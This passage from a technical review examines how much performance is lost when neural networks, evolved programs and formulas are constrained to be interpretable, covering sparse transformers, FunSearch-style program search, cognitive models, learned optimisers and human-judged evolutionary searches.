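The reported margins of error for ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B6 are identical on all four data sets, which suggests a copying mistake. Li and King also didn't report the accuracy of a network found by the same search without prototypes, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the prototypes from differences between the underlying networks.

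The explanation is also incomplete, because it shows which two patches the network rates as similar but not why. The network may have matched two wings by their shape, their colour or the blurred leaves behind them. Li and King acknowledge that the part of the network that extracts features is still difficult to understand.

### Human choices in the design space

A search with no interpretability objective is still restricted. XNAS could only rearrange convolutions, pooling and direct copies inside a cell, because people already knew these parts work well on images. Such a cell-based space excludes most possible networks before the search begins.

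Designs in these search spaces often have similar scores. In the accuracy-only search on CIFAR-10, the median network in the population scored only 3.4 points below the best. After full training, the errors of XNAS and the three earlier searches were within 0.6 points of each other. By contrast, adding filters and training for longer reduced the error of XNAS's best architecture from about 12% to 4.45%.

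If most designs in a space score about the same, restricting the search to readable ones will probably lower the best score only slightly. But the unrestricted search may also miss better designs outside the space. Suppose the best network in a cell-based space scores 95, the best readable one in it scores 94.5, and a different kind of network would score 99. The optimum gap is half a point within the space, but it could be as much as 4.5 points when measured against every possible network. An engineer can't tell from a narrow spread of scores which figure is closer to the truth.

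Researchers have tried looser search spaces. In a randomly wired network, an algorithm generates the pattern of connections, but the parts it connects are still ordinary convolutions. AutoML-Zero, a program search by Google researchers, builds a whole learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations, without assuming layers. Looser spaces contain more unfamiliar designs but also more useless ones. Almost any stack of convolutions learns something about images, while a random list of arithmetic operations usually learns nothing. Human-made restrictions can therefore help a search with a small evaluation budget, as in the earlier example with 10¹⁵ designs.

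### Transformers with few connections

A constraint on the weights affects what the network computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. The models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and they learned to predict Python code. This is ordinary training rather than a search that scores many separate designs, but it raises the same question of how much a constraint reduces performance.

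After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models start with nearly all their weights in use and become gradually sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The program also limits how many values inside the model can be active at once, usually to one in four.

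Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons. To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They froze each removed part at its average value. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task, and they measured its size by counting its connections.

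On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part of the model finds the mark and copies its type.

The researchers also understood a circuit in one model well enough to predict some of the model's mistakes. The model determines how many closing brackets a list needs by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to explain.

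### What the sparse models cost

How much capability a sparse model loses depends on what researchers hold fixed. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero without changing the total number, the circuits shrank and the model became worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability. A larger model has more places for the same number of connections, so training can find more useful ones.

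Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both in training and in use. This increase is far larger than the four- to sevenfold increase that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured for checkable programs.

Much of the extra computation is probably multiplication by zero. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse weights are scattered, so the fast circuits are hard to use without also processing the zeros. Better software could reduce the extra computation, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built hardware would need extra wiring to fetch scattered weights and could not make sparse models as efficient as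 dense ones.

They therefore expect that people will never be able to train the most capable models this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes that limit as a challenge and notes that the method needs substantial extra computation. More training data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it didn't solve the problem.

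Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid losing capability by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with translators between their internal states. They could then find a meaningful part of the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. Changing the sparse model's record of a quotation mark's type made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line, showed a weaker effect. The dense model keeps all its capability, but people have to trust that the sparse model represents it accurately.

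### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the whole model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

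Drori then gave the procedure a nonsensical task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". The procedure still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (parts of the model) that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. Removing parts of a large network can apparently create a behaviour that the full network did not have.

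Another test used sentences with two people, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. The sentences used to extract the circuit always paired a male and a female, so a circuit could succeed on them either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But the procedure often returned a circuit that failed completely on those sentences, which would give anyone studying it a clear but wrong explanation of the model.

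Drori blames the procedure for extracting circuits, not sparse training. His version also set the removed parts to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had partly guarded against false explanations by checking that the full model failed when they removed only the circuit, but they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

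Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this repaired most of the damage. A weight counted as interpretable only if its best rule also worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

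| Model | Share of nonzero weights that were reliably interpretable |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

These figures support the claim that sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. The sparse models' advantage also comes mainly from having fewer weights to explain. Drori's two models have the same architecture, but about 98% of the sparse one's weights are zero. For every million weights, the sparse model has about 1,900 that are interpretable and 18,000 that are not, while the dense one has about 15,000 and 985,000. A rule for when a weight matters is also only a partial explanation, since it doesn't describe what the weight contributes.

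### Limiting active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once and does not constrain the weights. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each word separately. Only the eight most active neurons in each block pass on a signal, and the rest output zero. This should encourage each neuron to specialise.

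Interpretability was measured by having a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to identify which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time for the constrained model and 61% for an unconstrained model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. An unconstrained model with the same number of neurons as the constrained one scored 67%, so the improvement wasn't due to size alone.

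They trained 35 models with different widths and limits, which makes the cost easier to calculate than in most such work. Their fitted formula for the loss is

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is proportional to the number of neurons and K is the number that may be active. Lowering K from 64 to 8 at a fixed width raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide compensates for it. Compared with no limit at all, the cost was higher. The unconstrained model that matched the main model's loss had only an eighth as many neurons.

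An eightfold increase in neurons is much smaller than a hundredfold increase in computation, but the two figures come from different constraints. A neuron may have a clear meaning even when its thousands of weights are hard to follow. All 35 models had only five layers, were trained on children's stories, and used the same random seed. The formula may not hold for a large model trained on varied text.

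### A language model built around named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is much larger, with about eight billion weights. Part of its computation passes through a layer in which individual units stand for named concepts. A person can see which concepts are active and replace their values. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

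This is evidence that a language model can be useful under such a constraint, though it comes from the model's developers. It doesn't show how much the constraint itself reduces performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training. With equal training, the shortfall might disappear, or it might remain because the concept layer limits what the model can learn. Training the same architecture on the same data, with and without the concept layer, would distinguish between these explanations.

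Giving a model named concepts also doesn't guarantee that people can control its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 concepts, alongside Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The researchers replaced the values of Steerling's concepts while it was running to see whether its answers would change. They conclude in the paper's title that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". If that holds for Steerling-8B, its users may see that the model has represented the right concept but still be unable to make it give the right answer.

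## Readable programs compared with neural networks on the same tasks

Steerling-8B and the sparse transformers are still neural networks, with constraints meant to make their parts understandable. A search can also write an ordinary program instead of a network. In a few fields, researchers have tried both on the same task.

### How FunSearch works

Many of these program searches descend from FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, first applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The points come from a grid with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the grid's edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Nobody knows the maximum size beyond six dimensions.

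A person first writes a scoring function and a skeleton. The skeleton builds a cap set by rating every point in the grid, then repeatedly adding the highest-rated point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that rates the points. It begins with a function that gives every point the same rating, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations, called islands, and selects two programs from it, favouring high scores.
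2. It puts both programs in a prompt, the weaker one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. The prompt ends with the heading of an empty version 2.
3. A language model fills in version 2, often by combining or extending ideas from the other two.
4. An evaluator runs the new program. If it works, FunSearch stores it on the same island with its score.

Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

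FunSearch includes a mild interpretability constraint. It groups programs that have the same score on every test and favours the shorter ones within each group, so a short program never displaces a better one. The skeleton is a stronger restriction because it rules out every program with a different structure. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that it improved results overall, since the language model didn't have to keep rewriting the routine parts, where any mistake would ruin the program.

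FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, but only four of 140 runs (about 3%) did so. Its results took about a million samples from the language model.

Reading the code led to a further improvement. A related problem is to find the number C such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points when n is large. One evolved program raised the proven lower limit on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that this program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and confirmed that its solution was symmetric. They then searched only for symmetric solutions and reached 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. They found this restriction by reading a program, although symmetric solutions needn't be readable themselves.

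FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rules do this only if the item nearly fills the bin, and otherwise choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On the largest simulated problems, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. The researchers compared these rules only with hand-written ones, so the result doesn't show whether a neural network would have done better.

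### Predicting what people and animals choose

Psychologists can compare readable models of behaviour with neural networks. In a typical experiment, a person, rat or fly repeatedly chooses between a few options whose rewards change over time, and researchers try to predict each choice from the earlier ones. A hand-made model might store a value for each option and move it towards each new reward from that option. If the stored value is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new value is 0.6. Such models are easy to read, but neural networks usually predict the choices better.

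Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write cognitive models as programs. Each program takes the previous choice, the previous reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice and an updated memory. The search writes the program, and ordinary optimisation then fits its adjustable numbers, such as learning rates, to each individual. On data from three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made model for each species.

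*Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), an early account of work on evolving readable programs, reports that a simple neural network predicted choices significantly better than the evolved programs did. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes a much smaller search, in which a language model writes three candidate models in each of ten rounds and receives their fit to the data as feedback.

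A successor called DataDIVER, which uses AlphaEvolve instead of FunSearch, closed most of the gap. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) applied it to five data sets in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They ran the search three times on each data set, for 100,000 steps per run, and selected programs only for accurate prediction. For the networks, they tried 72 combinations of size, learning rate and random seed, training each for 100,000 steps. They tested both the programs and the networks on individuals that the search had not used.

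Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices the subject made. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for two successive choices give a score of 0.6. Small differences in score matter because they compound over many choices. A model that scores 61% makes a sequence of 100 choices about five times as probable as one that scores 60%.

| Data set | Program's lead over the best hand-made model (points) | Program's lead over the network (points) |
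|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

On average, the programs and the networks did about equally well. But the programs were hard to understand, even though they had many comments and familiar variable names. They were 2.7 times as long as the hand-made models, and one program tracked 20 quantities, several of which did nearly the same thing.

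Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search to simplify the programs. Each run rejected programs below a minimum score, set to preserve 50%, 75% or 90% of the first search's improvement over the hand-made model. Among the remaining programs, the search favoured those with low Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand based on how many different names and operations it contains and how often each appears. A language model then rewrote the winning programs with clearer layout and comments, and an automatic test checked that they still behaved the same way.

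| Program | Improvement preserved | Halstead effort | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 100% | 100% | long, redundant and complex |
| High floor | at least 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| Medium floor | at least 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | at least 50% | 10% | readily understandable |

Halstead effort exaggerates differences in length, because doubling a program's length without introducing new names or operations quadruples its effort. A program with a tenth of the effort of another may still be about a third as long. The researchers' printed low-floor example fits on one page.

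The programs that matched the networks were therefore not easy to read. If the low-floor programs scored exactly at their floors, they lost about 2.9 points on the human data, 0.7 on the two-step task and 0.25 on each of the others. They would then trail the networks by almost four points on the human data, half a point on the two-step task and a tenth of a point on the fly data, but still lead on the monkey data. These are rough estimates because the researchers set the floors on the individuals used for the search and tested the programs on others.

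Readability did not reduce predictive performance relative to the hand-made models. The low-floor programs had 59% of the hand-made models' Halstead effort, and of all 58 evolved programs, 54 predicted significantly better than the hand-made models.

The readable programs also gave Kasenberg and colleagues patterns to look for in the data. In the human task, several programs replaced the value of a chosen option with its latest reward, while the values of the other options drifted towards the recent average. If people choose this way, a high reward should make them more likely to repeat the choice on the next turn but more likely to switch later. The researchers checked the data and found this pattern, which the usual model doesn't predict. They caution that a program can predict choices well without describing what happens in the brain.

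### Other differences between the two sides

Readability doesn't explain the whole difference between a program and a network, because the two also start with different knowledge. The language model that writes the programs has learned from a large amount of text, and the evolved programs use standard psychology terms such as "q-values" and "perseveration". A network starts with random weights. The early account of Castro and colleagues' work also reports that more informative prompts produced better programs.

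Kasenberg and colleagues also fitted the programs and networks to the data differently. For the monkeys and both groups of rats, they trained a separate network for each animal. They derived a program's structure from half of all the animals and fitted only its adjustable numbers to one animal at a time. This difference may explain why the programs did so well on the monkey data. Even the hand-made model beat the network there, probably because there was too little data for each animal. The network did better on the human data, where the researchers trained the networks on many people together.

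DataDIVER's second search allows a cleaner comparison, because the accurate and the simplified programs came from the same language model, data and scoring method. The main remaining difference is that the simplified programs got extra searching. But the researchers chose the acceptable loss in advance and measured how simple the programs could become, so each result is one point on a trade-off curve that more searching could still shift.

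Networks also vary in how hard they are to understand. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that networks with one to four units often predict choices as well as larger ones across six tasks of this kind, and that researchers could interpret the small networks. The choices apparently depend on only a few remembered quantities, which a short program can easily store, so these tasks favour programs.

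### An evolved formula and a learned network for training other networks

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (how steeply the error changes with that weight, and in which direction) and one of the squared gradient.

Researchers at Google evolved a simpler rule called Lion. As *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains, Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every weight by the same amount. If the result is 0.003 for one weight and −40 for another, and the step size is 0.001, the first weight falls by 0.001 and the second rises by 0.001. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one average instead of two.

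*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that the optimizer Lion raised a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2% and cut the computation for training on another image collection by up to a factor of five. On language modelling, it performed similarly to Adam or better. In some settings, its advantage was small or not statistically significant. Lion's formula is short partly because the researchers added a step to simplify what the search had found.

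VeLO, also from Google, does the same job with a neural network. For each block of weights, one part of it produces the settings for a smaller network, which calculates the change to each weight. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, report that on over 14% of their test tasks, it trained models more than 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. VeLO has no settings to tune, and it usually beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW had been tuned with 1,000 trials per problem. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, points out that the user must still tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will take.

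The two searches differed greatly in scale. The search that produced Lion scored about 30,000 programs in a single run, starting from hand-made optimisers. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 333 years on one of Google's AI chips.

The published figures don't show how much performance Lion loses by being readable. Lion's fivefold saving was measured in computation on one image dataset, while VeLO's speed-up was measured in training steps on different tasks, and a step takes longer when a network calculates it. VeLO may also save tuning work, which neither figure includes. A fair test would give both optimisers the same tasks, total computation and number of tuning attempts.

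### Learning algorithms designed as code and as networks

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers took several parts of that algorithm and used different methods to design replacements for each.

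One method evolved the weights of a neural network over many rounds, with a population of 64. A second, symbolic distillation, used genetic programming to find a formula of at most 40 or 60 symbols that imitated the finished network. In the third, the language model o3-mini proposed programs, starting from a hand-written algorithm and using the scores of its earlier proposals as feedback. Such searches test tens of programs, so this method used far fewer trials than evolving the network did.

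The table compares the evolved network with the language model's program. Training used either a simulated four-legged robot or four small arcade games, and the new tasks included other robots and games.

| Part being designed | Inputs | Better on the training tasks | Better on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on large changes of behaviour | 2 | network | program |
| A simple optimiser | 8 | program | program |
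| An optimiser with extra information | 20 | network | network |
| The same optimiser with memory | 20 | network | program |

With 20 inputs and no memory, both readable methods failed badly. The language model's proposals often produced errors when run, and it couldn't make good use of the extra inputs even when each one was explained. Symbolic distillation found formulas that were almost constant. One used only one of 19 measurements, and that measurement changed only the amount of random noise in the result.

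The program's success in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The language model started from Adam and ended with something very similar, so most of the performance came from an algorithm people had already designed. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for its programs separately on every task, including the new ones. Each design method ran only once per setting, so another run could have changed some of the results.

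Goldie and colleagues did not try either readable method on a fifth algorithm, LPG, which has 19 inputs and a memory. A formula that used the last 20 steps would need about 380 variables, far too many for symbolic regression. The language model had no suitable hand-written algorithm to start from.

DiscoRL, a strong but opaque design from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network as its learning rule. The network also determines what the agent should learn to predict. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an average score of 13.86 across the middle half of its Atari results, higher than any earlier hand-made rule achieved on that benchmark. The rule also worked on games outside its training, such as NetHack, and a version trained on more varied environments did better. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe some of what the predictions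 capture, such as upcoming large rewards, on their project page for *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Measuring how much of DiscoRL's performance depends on the rule being a network would require a program search with the same inputs and computation.

Sometimes people can replace the network after the search. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a learned network that computed the penalty in the first row of the table. The researchers analysed the network and used what they learned to write a short formula by hand, so the final algorithm was readable even though the search was free to use an opaque design. But this penalty depends on only two quantities, so a person can plot everything the network does, which would be much harder with 20 inputs.

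### A formula that people can calculate but not explain

The same penalty also shows that a formula can be readable without being understood. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. The standard hand-made penalty applies only when a change goes too far in the right direction. If a good action with A = 1 becomes 1.5 times as likely and the limit is 1.2, the penalty is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The same increase for a bad action with A = −1 carries no penalty, so that the next update can reverse the mistake.

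Goldie and colleagues' symbolic distillation produced this formula after training on the four-legged robot:

penalty = (tanh(tanh(log r)²) + (0.99 · log r)²) / D

Here, tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and D is the larger of tanh(0.19 · |A|) and 0.78 · max(0.53, 0.50 − A, 1 − r). An agent trained with this formula did about as well as one trained with the network it imitates.

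Anyone with a calculator can calculate the penalty, which is 0.74 for the good action above and 0.26 for the bad one. A mathematician can also prove that it is never negative and that it is zero when the probability doesn't change. But it is hard to see why a mistaken change should be penalised at all, why the penalty should be almost three times as large for the good action, or what 0.53 stands for. The formula contains these numbers because they reproduce the network's outputs, and the network has its weights because they scored well, but neither fact gives a reason that a person could apply to another problem.

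The language model's program for the arcade games is easier to reason about. It calculates x = log(r)/0.2 and f = x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2), and returns the larger of f · A and zero. Since f is never negative, a reader can see that the program never penalises a change to an action that turned out worse than expected. An engineer could decide before training whether that is acceptable, and could change it with one edit.

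### Control policies and the number of inputs

A control policy chooses an agent's actions directly, so a readable policy would let people check what a robot or vehicle will do. Zhou and colleagues cite several searches that combine evolution with reinforcement learning to produce decision trees for this purpose. They also argue that every problem has a minimum complexity, below which no model can reach the required accuracy. This is true by definition, because they define a problem's complexity by the simplest model that is good enough, so it doesn't tell an engineer in advance whether a small tree will be good enough.

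The number and meaning of the inputs help indicate whether a readable program can match a neural network. To balance a pole on a moving cart, a controller needs the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole and how fast it is rotating. A rule such as "push towards the side where the pole is falling" uses these quantities directly. An Atari screen consists of about 100,000 colour values, and a ball can appear almost anywhere on it. A decision tree that tested one value at a time would need separate branches for a huge number of positions. A network could first find the ball and pass its coordinates to a short program, but then people would understand only the program.

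This fits the results for learning algorithms, where programs did well with two or eight inputs and failed with 20. The form of the task also matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a computer can score candidates quickly, the score reflects small improvements, and a person can supply a skeleton with one part left to evolve. Bin packing meets all three conditions.

However, readable programs do not always match neural networks on tasks with few inputs. The human choice task has only four options and one reward per turn, yet the network predicted better than even a program written with no limit on its complexity. The simplified programs also lost the most accuracy on this task, making it the clearest case in this group where people would have to choose between better prediction and a readable model.

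## Searches in which people judge or approve the candidates

People can weigh accuracy against readability after a search has finished, or they can judge candidates while it is still running, as in interactive evolution. The main difficulty with interactive evolution is the time it takes. FunSearch needed about a million samples for its results, and at ten seconds per sample, one person would take almost 350 eight-hour days to judge that many.

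### How slow judging changes the fixed-budget gap

In the invented traffic-light example, the free search scored 94 and the constrained search 90 after 40,000 evaluations. This comparison applies when a computer can tell which programs are interpretable. If a person has to judge every program, 1,000 judgements take almost three hours, and by then the constrained search has reached only 78. A free search that scores 40,000 programs in that time would lead by 16 points, 12 due to the slow judging and 4 due to the restriction itself.

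One remedy is to let the computer search alone and have the person judge only the finalists. Judging 100 finalists takes 17 minutes. If each finalist has a 5% chance of being readable, independently of the others, there is a 99% chance that at least one is readable. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the person will probably reject all 100. So this approach works only if the search produces some readable designs. Looking through the finalists can also be tedious. *rEGGression* (2025) describes the hundreds of formulas that symbolic regression can produce as a burden on users, and offers an interactive tool for exploring them.

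Another remedy is to spread the work over many people. In two months, over 1,000 players of the game Galactic Arms Race evolved 379,081 weapons, which is still well below FunSearch's million samples.

A person can also judge perhaps 100 candidates and leave the rest to a model trained on those judgements. The search may then find designs that the model wrongly rates as readable. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) reports that people's choices often agreed with some standard measure of interpretability, but that the measure they agreed with differed between data sets. It concludes that optimising for human interpretability will always require studies with people, though a well-planned search can reduce their number.

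### ML-PIE: learning one user's idea of a readable formula

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, built a system called ML-PIE. While NSGA-II evolves formulas, the user sees two at a time and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A neural network learns from these clicks to score each formula's interpretability, and NSGA-II uses that score as its second objective, alongside error. The network's inputs are six features of a formula, such as its length, its number of constants and how deeply its non-arithmetic operations are nested.

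The user clicks on one of two formulas and never has to put a number on interpretability. Suppose the network scores the first formula at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, but the user clicks on the first. The training loss is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and training reduces it by raising the first score relative to the second. If the user had clicked on the second, the loss would have been −0.3.

To make each click informative, the program calculates every score ten times, each time with a random selection of the network's neurons switched off, and shows the user the formulas whose scores vary most. Before the first click, the network trains on 100 random formulas, scored with the linear model from the survey described earlier.

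Sixty-one engineering students took part in 94 sessions, 49 on house prices in Boston and 45 on credit risk in Germany. Each session lasted about ten minutes and evolved 256 formulas over 50 generations, or roughly 12,800 candidates. Students made at least 100 judgements in about half of the sessions. Judging every candidate at ten seconds each would have taken about 36 hours.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with two fixed measures of interpretability, the survey model and the number of symbols. The table gives the average error on new data, measured as a percentage of the variance for house prices and as the percentage of wrong answers for credit. The "middle" formula is halfway along the search's Pareto front.

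| Measure of interpretability | Housing, most accurate | Housing, middle | Credit, most accurate | Credit, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's judgements | 26.5 | 34.2 | 26 | 27 |
| Survey model | 26.7 | 29.5 | 27 | 28 |
| Number of symbols | 26.5 | 28.7 | 27 | 28 |

Formulas evolved with users' judgements tended to have slightly higher errors on the housing data, but on new data the difference was significant in only two comparisons, both for the middle housing formulas. The loss of about five points there is hard to interpret, because the middle of one front may be more readable than the middle of another. Virgolin and colleagues suspect that the network's scores were noisy, which makes it harder to distinguish good candidates from bad ones during evolution. They suggest giving the search more computation.

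The experiment shows that a search's results can depend heavily on where the judgements come from. It can't show how much accuracy a search without the interpretability requirement would have gained, because all three searches selected for interpretability.

The short sessions may also have raised the error. In the GP-GOMEA experiments described earlier, formulas with at most 15 nodes had a typical error of 22.1% on the same housing data. ML-PIE allowed up to 25 nodes, yet its most accurate formulas had an average error of 26.5%, the same as those from the search that counted symbols and involved no user. The studies used different methods and data splits, but a search short enough for a student to sit through probably misses some good formulas.

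### Whether users preferred the formulas they had helped to shape

At the end of each session, the students compared formulas from their own run with formulas of similar accuracy from the other two searches, without knowing which was which. For the simplest formulas, it made little difference how the search had measured interpretability. For more complex ones, the students usually preferred those from their own run. This preference was strongest on the housing data, where they favored their own run's formulas over those from the search that counted symbols by about 20%. On the credit data, they preferred the formulas from the symbol-counting search by about 7%.

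These preferences are weak evidence of understanding. The formulas used labels such as x₁₂, and nobody told the students what the variables meant, so they could judge only how complicated a formula looked. The students also mostly agreed. On a distance scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the distance expected between random rankings, the rankings learned from two students were about 0.13 apart on average, compared with 0.25 between a student's ranking and one based on length. One model trained on many people's judgements might therefore do nearly as well as a personal one, with far less work for each user.

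Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested a more general version of ML-PIE in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024). They began with simulated users, programs that chose between formulas by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, was to choose the shorter formula, and another penalised each symbol according to its position. Simulating users let them vary the user's taste and behaviour separately.

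In seven of ten comparisons on new data, users with different rules got significantly different accuracy. The accuracy lost to a readability requirement therefore depends partly on what a particular reader finds easy to read.

The timing of the answers did not significantly affect the overall trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Some simulated users answered every eight seconds in the first half of the run and every two seconds in the second half, and others did the reverse. Using a network that had finished learning before the search began made no significant difference to the trade-off either. This suggests that a search can cope with a measure of interpretability that changes as it runs, provided the user gives enough answers.

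The real users were 42 students who took part without reward, and they made too few judgements, only about 50 per run. When the researchers tested them as in the first study, the students on average preferred the formulas made without their help. The network often predicted their choices wrongly. Students who had made more judgements tended to prefer the formulas made with their help, but they may also have been more careful or more interested.

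Besides lack of effort, another possible explanation is that this version gave the network more to learn. For the housing data, it described each formula with 24 numbers instead of six. The simulations had already shown that more detailed descriptions can capture more complicated tastes but need many more judgements. Choosing the pairs the network was most uncertain about worked better than choosing pairs at random only after 200 to 400 judgements, far more than most people would give in ten minutes.

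In an interactive search, tired users may stop answering or answer carelessly, and designers who expect this make the search smaller. Nadizar and colleagues kept their populations small and their runs short partly because they feared that users would get bored.

Simulated users don't get bored as real people do, and their choices can also differ. *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025) reports that people made the same choice as the simulated user in only about half of the trials. The final error was higher than in simulations, yet the participants overwhelmingly preferred the method that used their choices. People may want something the error doesn't measure, so a higher error isn't always worse for them.

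### Breeding pictures without a target

The strongest evidence in favour of human selection comes from the website Picbreeder. Its users saw 15 similar images, typically clicked on the most interesting one, and then saw a new set of variations on it (Quanta Magazine, 2019). A program similar to a small neural network generated each image. Users could publish their images for others to continue breeding from. In seven years, over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images, according to Stanley's presentation *The Picbreeder Experiment*. Some looked like real objects, such as butterflies or faces.

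Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, then made some of these images the targets of automated searches with the same evolutionary algorithm, but the searches mostly failed to reach them. They argue that the failure "cannot be blamed on the evolutionary algorithm", because it had already produced the same images under human selection. They suggest that setting an objective may itself do harm.

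A useful intermediate step can score badly, as x·x + 1 does in the first formula example. The images that lead to a butterfly may not look like butterflies, and a search that selects for resemblance to the final image will discard them. A person choosing images without a target might keep one because it looks interesting for another reason.

However, the targets were images that somebody had already reached. Some of the thousands of lineages were likely to produce something striking, but users asked to breed one particular butterfly might have failed too. An automated search also needs a measure of how similar two images are, and a better measure might have improved the results.

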